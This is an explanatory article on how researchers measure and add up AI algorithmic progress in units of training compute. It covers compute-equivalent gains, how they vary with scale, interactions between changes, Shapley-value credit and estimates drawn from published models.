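# Measuring Different AI Improvements in a Common Unit: The Problem of Adding Up Algorithmic Progress

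## How a single change is measured in training compute

Algorithmic progress in AI is the reduction over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It can come from different kinds of changes. Within one year, a lab might adopt a new activation function (the simple formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output), a cleaner dataset and a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of data). Measuring the total progress from these changes requires a common unit. They have no natural one, so researchers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For each change, they estimate how much training compute it saves.

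### Pretraining, loss and the scaling curve

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this stage.

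Pretraining has its own score, the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. To compute it, researchers show the model text it has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. The test text has to be the same for every model being compared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures for 13 OpenAI models, all scored on one fixed dataset from the company's own code. Even on the same text, scores can be hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

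The other common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark points are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts the error rate by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts it by less than half.

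Training compute gets around this because performance rises with it fairly predictably. Take one fixed method, train models with it at several compute budgets, and plot performance against compute. The result is that method's scaling curve. For loss it usually has the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the irreducible loss that no model can get below on that text, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves to small models that they trained on web text. For a modern design they used E = 1.9 and found α = 0.093. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 2^(−0.093), which takes about 6% off it.

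### The compute-equivalent gain

A useful change moves the scaling curve to the left, so reaching the same performance takes less compute. If the old method needs 10 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new method needs 5, the compute-equivalent gain is 10/5, or 2×. Developers often call this a compute multiplier.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps. They had post-training techniques in mind, but the recipe works for any change:

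1. Train a model with compute C, without the change, and measure its performance p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, with the change, and measure its performance p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach p\* without the change.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Both models have to make the best use of their compute. If the first one is badly trained, the gain includes the waste.

The third step is the hard one because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model. One way to estimate C′ is to read it off the old method's scaling curve. Suppose that at equal compute the change multiplies the reducible loss by a factor r below 1. Solving the formula above for the compute the old method would need to reach the same loss gives a gain of r^(−1/α). With α = 0.093, a 6% cut in reducible loss is equivalent to about 2× the compute, and a 10% cut to about 3×. Small differences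 in loss, including measurement errors, therefore produce large differences in the estimated compute gain.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often used a cruder method, which gives only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20×. The size of a gain depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that extra training on a carefully cleaned scientific dataset gave a gain of about 5× on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67× on mathematics.

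A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also depends on which older method the new one is compared with, and it may depend on the compute budget. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving way for a model to use earlier text, which helps small models little and large ones much more. For such cases, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a CEG function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If the two methods' scaling curves are parallel when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, f is constant and a single number is enough.

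The measured compute gain can depend on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the question of whether the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 performance is larger or smaller than the compute that 2024 algorithms save when they only have to match 2020 performance. People often treat these two amounts as one number.

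Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the 2025 scaling curve, matching the 2026 model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3×. Relative to the 2025 baseline, the company's effective compute has grown tenfold, 3× from more training compute and about 3.3× from better methods.

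### Why gains multiply, and how to share out the credit

Each gain divides the compute that remains after the others, so gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown found this pattern when they measured how much less compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute (22 × 2). GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes but more operations per pass, a factor of 0.38, so it used only about 4 times less compute (11 × 0.38).

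Suppose the lab's new dataset is worth 3×, its optimizer 1.5× and its activation function 1.2×, and that each keeps its value when combined with the others, which is often not true of real changes. The total is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4×. A training run that used to take 54 units of compute now takes 10, a saving of 44.

The amount of compute the same dataset saves depends on when the lab adopts it. If the lab adopts it first, training compute falls from 54 units to 18, and the dataset accounts for 36 of the 44 units saved. If the lab adopts it last, training compute falls from 30 units to 10, and the dataset accounts for 20. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A change's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Here the dataset's share is ln 3 / ln 5.4, or 65%, the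 optimizer's is 24%, and the activation function's is 11%.

Gundlach and colleagues report their results in this way. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, extrapolated from small experiments to the budgets of 2023, and it breaks down into three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
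| Rebalancing compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6× | 12% |

Log shares can make a result look quite different from the raw factors. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that between 2019 and 2025 better data improved efficiency by 12.0× and better model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) by 3.7×. They say data brought 3.24 times more of the efficiency gain (12.0 divided by 3.7). In log shares, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain and model recipes for 34%, a ratio of less than two to one.

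### The kinds of change

A full account of progress would have to cover at least seven kinds of change.

- Architecture, the structure of the network. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, displaced the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time.
- Optimizers. Developers commonly train Transformers with AdamW, which adapts its step size for each parameter, instead of plain stochastic gradient descent.
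- Data. Open researchers in 2019 had OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had voted up. By 2025 they had UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered.
- The split of compute between model size and data. Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI advised in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion.
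- Post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.
- Inference methods, which change how people run a finished model. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work step by step. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 9× on many benchmarks, for about ten times the running cost.
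- Systems engineering. FlashAttention reorganises one of the Transformer's main calculations so that chips spend less time moving data around. The answer stays mathematically the same.

The unit suits the first four kinds best, though even among these, data is hard to measure. Patel and Han varied the text their models learned from, so they could not compare the models by loss on a fixed text and used ten benchmarks instead. Pretraining loss does not reflect post-training at all. Inference methods improve performance by using computation that the training total leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1×. That seems a poor description of a technique that almost everyone adopted. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of work on models may have been to make much larger training runs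 possible, which a measure of savings at a fixed performance will mostly miss.

### What counts as one change

Adding up changes requires a list of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) compiles one for two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list draws on the developers' technical reports for these models and their predecessors, and includes only pretraining methods that the developers used or cited as inspiration. It has 36 entries: nine methods for spreading training over many chips, eight changes to architecture, seven ways to make each training step more efficient, six changes to the training process, four changes to data and tokenization, and two studies of how to divide up a compute budget.

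Barnett marks 13 of the 36 changes in the inventory as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. These are mostly systems work like FlashAttention. Their gains in training compute should be close to 1×, so they would add almost nothing to a total in this unit.

The entries also vary widely in how much they cover. The Transformer is one row, although it combined a new use of attention with a way of encoding word order and several existing components. Rotary position embedding, a later way of encoding word order, has its own row, and an adjustment to one of its settings has another. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several tokens ahead, appears twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's version. Fill-in-the-middle training also appears twice, the second time for DeepSeek's validation of it. Merging these three pairs would leave 33 entries, while splitting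 the Transformer into its components would add more.

This doesn't affect the total, provided that someone measures the whole package against one reference algorithm, but it does affect any statement about the typical change. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is highly concentrated, with the move from LSTM to Transformer accounting for 72% of it on the logarithmic scale. They get this result partly because they treat the move as a single step. In experiments, researchers tend to count as one change whatever they can switch off while the rest of the model still trains. This is workable, but it depends on how the designers happened to divide up the model.

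For each of the 36 innovations in the inventory, Barnett estimated how much compute researchers spent on developing it. The estimates range from a negligible amount for nine innovations to nearly 4 × 10²³ FLOP for multi-token prediction. Barnett left estimates of the gain from each innovation to future work.

Several groups would like the total anyway. Forecasters need it because fast progress in software could let labs reach a given capability with far less compute, and let others follow soon after, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It is also an input to models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Economists and historians of technology can compare it with progress in hardware. Hernandez and Brown report a 44× gain for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, compared with 11× over the same years from Moore's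 law, the long-running trend in chip efficiency. Policymakers have a more immediate use for the total, because some rules and proposals require developers to report training runs above a set number of FLOP, or would ban such runs. Barnett warns that algorithmic progress may limit how well this works. If methods improve by a total of 10×, a run at a tenth of the threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover.

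## When separate gains can be multiplied together

The 5.4× total for the lab with a new dataset, optimizer and activation function rested on the assumption that each change kept its value when combined with the others. In general, multiplying separately measured gains gives the true total only if each gain is the same at every compute budget and regardless of which other changes are present. Otherwise, the product can be too high or too low.

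### Gains as functions of compute

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish a CEG function from a CEG multiplier. The function f compares two methods by matching each old-method compute budget C with a new-method budget C/f(C). A multiplier is one value of this function and compares the new method with a particular model. If model M was trained by the old method with compute C, the new method's multiplier relative to M is f(C).

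The function has a limited domain because some methods stop improving. Suppose the old method can't get the loss on some text below 2.0, however much compute it has, and the new method reaches 1.95. No budget gives the old method a loss of 1.95, so no multiplier exists there (informally, it is infinite). At losses just above 2.0, a multiplier exists but can be enormous. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its version of the ratio, called efficiency leverage. The paper applies the ratio to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, and defines it only where an ordinary model with some larger budget can reach the same loss.

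The CEG function also gives an exact rule for combining two changes. Let f₁ be the function from the original method to the method with one change, and f₂ the function from there to the method with both. The total gain over the original method at budget C is

F(C) = f₁(C) · f₂(C / f₁(C))

Two gains can be multiplied together, even if they vary with scale, as long as researchers measure the second gain, f₂, with the first change already in place and at the smaller budget that the first change makes sufficient. In practice, people tend to multiply gains measured against the original method at whatever budget was convenient. Suppose one change gives 10× at every scale, and another gives 4× at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3× at 10¹⁹. Starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, the first change reduces the budget needed to 10¹⁹, where the second gives 3×, so the total is 10 × 3 = 30×. A lab that had tested both changes at 10²⁰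 FLOP would have expected 40×.

### How a gain can grow with scale

When both scaling curves are power laws, the CEG function has a simple form. Write L for the reducible part of the loss. Let the old method follow L = A·C^(−a) and the new one L = B·C^(−b), and let C′ be the budget at which the new method matches the old. Then

A·C^(−a) = B·C′^(−b)

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

f(C) = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

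If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as compute rises. If it has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks as compute rises, and the new method eventually becomes worse than the old one.

Exponents that look close can still have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

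Two power laws with unequal exponents also cross, and below the crossing point the method with the better exponent performs worse. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, draw an analogy with the theory of algorithms. A program whose running time is proportional to its input size, N, can be slower than one whose time grows with N² if it has a large constant factor. If the running times are 1,000·N and N², the N² program is faster below N = 1,000 and slower above it. People who can only run small inputs will sensibly choose the N² program. For the same reason, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, researchers may reject a training method after a small-scale test even though it would do better at large scale.

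Some gains vary with scale in other ways. Assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla split of compute between model size and data. They get about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1× at 10¹⁸, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. The Kaplan split was nearly right in the range that Kaplan's group had tested, so the gain almost disappears there before it rises. Someone who measured only at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP would have concluded that the gain was very small and did not depend on scale.

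Other tricks work at only one scale. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), calls them scale-specific and gives tuning tricks and particular learning-rate adjustments as examples. He suspects that some of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, are scale-specific. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, is at the other extreme. According to Epoch AI, it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

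### Fixing the old budget or the new one

The function f takes the old method's budget as its input. One can just as well start from the new method's budget C′ and work out how many times more compute the old method would need:

g(C′) = (A/B)^(1/a) · C′^(b/a − 1)

At any one level of performance, f and g give the same ratio. But a gain "at 10²² FLOP" could mean either of them, and the two values can differ greatly. The constants that Gundlach and colleagues fitted can illustrate the arithmetic, although their experiments stopped at far smaller budgets. With those constants, a Transformer would need about 340 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, while an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP.

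For power laws, this answers the question about direction that Anson Ho left open in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. If gains grow with scale, old algorithms fall short at new performance by a larger factor than new algorithms save at old performance. The two factors are equal if the curves are parallel, and the first is smaller if gains shrink with scale. Ho expected the distinction to matter most for methods developed many years apart, such as in 2014 and 2024, and noted that there was little reliable experimental evidence on it.

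Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring both directions. His aim was to separate software that is simply better from software that is better suited to the bigger computers of its time. He suggested two matches between an old chess program and a new one:

- Run the old program on the hardware of its own day, and find the least compute with which the new program can beat it.
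- Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

In Christiano's made-up example, the new program needs 1% of the old hardware to match the old program, a gain of 100×, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new program. The 100× would be improvement at the job the old program was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 would be adaptation to scale. He added that the comparison on old hardware understates progress to the extent that people have stopped working on small machines.

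Testing a new chess program on little compute is fairly easy. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on an ordinary processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. It is harder to measure how much compute an old program needs to match a new one. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), an old program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against a current Stockfish, which shows that Rebel is worse but not by how much. The comparison worked better for two programs closer in strength, where the 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times more compute to match the 2021 version. Researchers who want to compare old and new language models face the same difficulty, since they would have to train an enormous LSTM to match a good modern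 Transformer.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply Christiano's distinction to image classifiers. They give quicksort, compared with the simpler bubble sort, as an example of a method that is better at any scale. To illustrate adaptation to scale, they cite a test by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. He gave a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier, only as much compute as a 1989 network, and it performed poorly.

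Fixing the level of performance instead of the budget doesn't remove the problem, because the measured rate of progress depends on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 5.4 months for 84% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. Old methods can reach an easy target by using more compute, but may not be able to reach a hard one at all. One response is to fit a single statistical model to many systems and derive one rate of progress from its parameters. Ho points out that this in effect averages over performance levels, needs a lot of data, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

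### Changes that affect one another

Even at a fixed level of performance, changes can interact. Suppose change X alone gives a 2× gain, change Y alone gives 3×, and the two together give 4×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 6×, which overstates the combined gain. X and Y are substitutes because their effects partly overlap, as when two data filters remove mostly the same junk pages. If the two together gave 12×, they would be complements, meaning each gives a larger gain when the other is present.

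Researchers can measure separate gains in two ways. They can add each change by itself to the old method (add-one-in), or they can start from the finished new method and remove each change by itself (leave-one-out, the usual form of an ablation). With X worth 2× alone and Y worth 3× alone, the two procedures give these totals:

| Relation between X and Y | True joint gain | Product of add-one-in gains | Product of leave-one-out gains |
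|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 4× | 2 × 3 = 6× | 1.33 × 2 = 2.67× |
| Independent | 6× | 2 × 3 = 6× | 2 × 3 = 6× |
| Complements | 12× | 2 × 3 = 6× | 4 × 6 = 24× |

In the bottom row, removing X from the finished system leaves Y's 3× gain, so X appears to be worth 12/3 = 4×. Removing Y leaves X's 2× gain, so Y appears to be worth 12/2 = 6×. Each estimate includes the benefit of combining X and Y, so multiplying the estimates counts that benefit twice.

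For two changes, the add-one-in and leave-one-out products err in opposite directions by the same factor. Let k be the joint gain divided by the product of the gains from each change alone, so that k is below 1 for substitutes and above 1 for complements. The add-one-in product equals the joint gain divided by k, and the leave-one-out product equals the joint gain times k.

So if the separate gains in an ablation study multiply to more than the joint gain, this is a sign that the changes are complements. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they removed components from a modern Transformer. They describe the combined gains as "sub-multiplicative", and the explanation they propose is that the components depend on each other, not that their gains overlap. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping only the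 engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. The gain from an optimizer likewise depends on the network it trains. They mention that Adam saves compute with Transformers, although most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or plain stochastic gradient descent.

In a longer list of changes, some pairs may be substitutes and others complements, and the errors can partly cancel. The product of the separate gains can therefore equal the joint gain even when the changes aren't independent. Researchers often assume independence to keep the number of experiments manageable. Tian and colleagues did so when they varied the design choices of mixture-of-experts models one at a time. But in the formula they later fitted, the effect of how finely the experts are divided depends on what share of them is active.

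### Dividing the credit

Even a precisely measured joint gain doesn't determine how much each change contributed. If X and Y together give a 4× gain, a lab that adopts X first might see 2× from X and then 2× from Y, while a lab that adopts Y first sees 3× from Y and then only 1.33× from X. Taking logarithms removes this dependence on order when the gains are constant, but not here, because the gain from each change depends on whether the other has already been adopted.

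One solution is to average each improvement's gain over all the orders in which the improvements can be added. This average is called the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. For gains that multiply, the average has to be geometric, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. X's average gain is √(2 × 1.33) = 1.63× and Y's is √(3 × 2) = 2.45×, and these multiply to exactly 4×. X accounts for 35% of the total log gain and Y for 65%.

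For n changes, let v(S) be the logarithm of the joint gain from a set S of them. The credit of change i, also as a logarithm, is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(Pᵢ plus i) − v(Pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders of adoption, and Pᵢ is the set of changes that come before i in a given order. This is the only rule under which the credits add up to the total, a change that never adds anything gets nothing, interchangeable changes get equal credit, and the credits for a sum of two scores are the sums of the credits for each. The calculation needs the joint gain of all 2ⁿ combinations of changes, and its results hold only for the scale at which researchers measured the gains. Erdil and Besiroglu used the method to divide progress in image classification among algorithms, compute and data.

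Fréchette and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, recommended it for collections of problem-solving programs. Standalone scores, they argued, reward near-copies of existing programs, while scores based on removing one program penalise groups of similar programs, even when it is essential to have at least one from the group. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, illustrate this with four programs and three problems:

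| Program | Problems it solves | Score alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 2016) | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (from 2015) | x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 (from 2015) | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 (from 2017) | x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing any one of programs 1, 2 and 3 doesn't reduce the number of problems solved, because the others can still solve the same ones. But together these programs solve two of the three problems, and the ordinary Shapley value gives them credit for that. The last column shows a variant, introduced by Kotthoff and colleagues, that averages only over orders consistent with the dates of invention. Program 1 scores zero on this variant because by 2016 other programs could already solve both of its problems.

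Kotthoff and colleagues consider the ordinary value reasonable for judging how useful a program is now, and the temporal value better for crediting ideas. When they compared versions of quicksort, one from 2009 ranked first by the ordinary value and one from 1961 by the temporal value. The temporal value would probably also suit a history of AI training methods, because it would measure each change alongside only those that came before it, which is roughly the situation its inventors faced.

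### The choice of baseline

If gains depend on scale, the choice of reference algorithm affects how fast progress appears to be, as well as how large. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of modern Transformers that all have the same mixture-of-experts design. Only their training compute grows from year to year, so the series includes no algorithmic innovation. Measured against LSTMs, their compute-equivalent gain still rises by about 63% a year, because the gain over LSTMs increases with compute. Measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at 2×, so its growth rate is zero.

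The finding of zero growth assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues based that figure on several published comparisons, but later evidence is against it. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from a given mixture-of-experts design rises as a power of the compute budget. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a good design. They then trained a model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token, which slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study's estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. With figures like these, the series would show some growth against dense Transformers. The logical point still holds, because growth would be zero against any baseline with a parallel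 scaling curve, such as the mixture-of-experts design itself.

Scale-dependent changes make historical trends easy to misread. Forethought explains that when analysts keep an old reference algorithm while compute grows, the rising value of one such change can look like a steady supply of new ones. Effective compute has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that the usual picture of effective compute assumes parallel scaling curves. If the curves aren't parallel, effective compute for the same models can grow at different rates depending on whether the baseline is 2012 or 2020.

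An alternative is to update the baseline each year and compare each year's method only with the previous year's. Suppose a lab's budget is 10²⁰ FLOP in the first year, 10²¹ in the second and 10²² in the third. In the first year it adopts one change, which gives gains of 2×, 4× and 8× at those budgets, and it makes no changes after that. With a fixed baseline, the measured gain doubles every year and reaches 8×. With an updated baseline, the yearly gains are 2×, 1× and 1×, and their product is 2×. The results differ by a factor of four because the change became more valuable as budgets grew, an increase that is counted as algorithmic progress under the fixed baseline but attributed to compute under the updated one. To reconcile the two figures, the lab would have to remeasure its first-year change at the third year's level of performance, as the exact rule for combining gains requires.

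Which baseline is better depends on the question. A fixed baseline shows how much compute the old methods would need to match today's models. It can be badly misleading in a forecast of what happens if training budgets stop growing, because the 100% annual growth it shows in this example would end as soon as the budget stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that fast growth in their own series, which is measured against a fixed old algorithm, does not guarantee any progress relative to current models.

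An updated baseline avoids that mistake, but it counts a change like the Transformer only at its value for the budgets of the year it arrived, even if it later became much more valuable. Errors in the yearly estimates also compound. If every estimate is 10% too high, the product over ten years is about 2.6 times the true value.

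## Totals estimated from published models

Testing changes one at a time, in combination and at several scales takes many training runs, so most researchers who want a total compare whole models from different years instead. They estimate how much less compute the later models needed for the same performance. This avoids multiplying separate gains, but the total includes everything that made later models better for their compute, including changes that may not count as algorithmic.

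### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown estimated the 44× gain for image classifiers by retraining old and new designs themselves. Using public code for popular networks, they trained each one until it matched their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images the network had processed by then. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

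Even this fairly direct comparison depended on details of training. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images but had already reached 78.8% after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. The newer networks were sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the optimizer's steps shrink during training. With the standard schedule, many of them reached AlexNet's level on the 31st pass, when the step size dropped by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised a network's measured efficiency by 2× to 4× without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

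The choice of target matters more, because the measured pace varies about tenfold between easy and hard accuracy targets. AlexNet's accuracy, about 63% when only the first guess counts, is near the easy end. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is one reason the 16-month figure understates progress.

### Fitting one equation to many models

They instead dropped the target and fit one statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. The model treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one in "effective compute" and one in "effective data". Each quantity grows with the actual amount of compute or data and with the year of publication. Any improvement associated with the year of publication, after accounting for compute and data, counts as algorithmic progress.

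On this measure, the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvements between pairs of well-known classifiers. Algorithms received between 25% and 70% of the credit, and growth in compute mostly received between 30% and 55%. Algorithms' share was larger in the early years.

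Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to text. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. To bring in progress over time, they replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

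N_eff = N · e^(g_N · (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · (Y − Y₀))

A model published in a later year then behaves like an older one with more parameters (N) and more data (D). For data, the fit estimates β, how fast the loss falls as datasets grow, and β_year, how fast it falls each year at a fixed dataset size. The growth rate of effective data, g_D, is β_year/β, and g_N is the corresponding ratio for parameters. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the halving time is ln 2 divided by that sum.

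Ho and colleagues collected scores for over 400 language models on Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, or on either of two collections of Wikipedia articles. Most scores came from about 200 papers, and they tested another 25 models themselves. Only about 231 models had all the information the equation needs, and a limit of three models per paper removed about 50 of those. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test text, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It also sets E to zero, because they couldn't estimate it well from their data.

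"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The uncertainty grows quickly when such rates compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a total of about 20,000×, while the two ends of the main interval give about 340× and 100 million×. Ho and colleagues put the total for 2014 to 2023 at around 22,000×, which they called a naive extrapolation. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the 22,000× figure with experiments on individual changes.

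Over the same years, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale physical compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42%. The Shapley analysis attributes a smaller share to algorithms, between 5% and 40%, because it divides up the fall in perplexity from one particular model to another. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, for example, it attributes 81% of the improvement to bigger models and datasets and 19% to algorithms. From an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, the share for algorithms is only 7%.

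Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding to their equation a constant that multiplies the loss of every Transformer in the data. They found that the architecture lowers reducible loss by 4.6%, which they converted to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. This gain would make the Transformer equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

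Other estimates of the same change are much higher. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 design to reach the same score on English-to-French translation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 352× by extrapolating their experiments to 2023 compute budgets. Part of the disagreement arises because the equation multiplies the loss by a constant, which limits how much a gain can grow with scale. The estimate by Ho and colleagues hardly changes between 10²² FLOP (6.6×) and 10²⁵ FLOP (7.2×). The time trend may also include some of the Transformer's effect, since nearly all the Transformers came late in the period. An equation like this is better suited to estimating the total than to estimating the effect of one change, for which Ho and colleagues recommend experiments.

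### The problem of selection

The equation assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and that relaxing it can bias the answer in either direction. To show this, he keeps only the data term of the equation and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

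The new quantity ε is how much better or worse a lab's methods are than is typical for the year. Nobody has measured it, so the regression leaves it out. This biases the estimates if ε is correlated with dataset size, which it probably is, because labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests.

Suppose labs with larger datasets also tend to have better methods, perhaps because skill in data engineering and skill in algorithms go together. Their losses are then low for two reasons, but the regression can only attribute the difference to data, so its estimate of β is too high. Because datasets have grown over the years, the regression then attributes too much of the historical fall in loss to that growth, and its estimate of β_year is too low. Both errors make the method understate the rate of progress, β_year/β.

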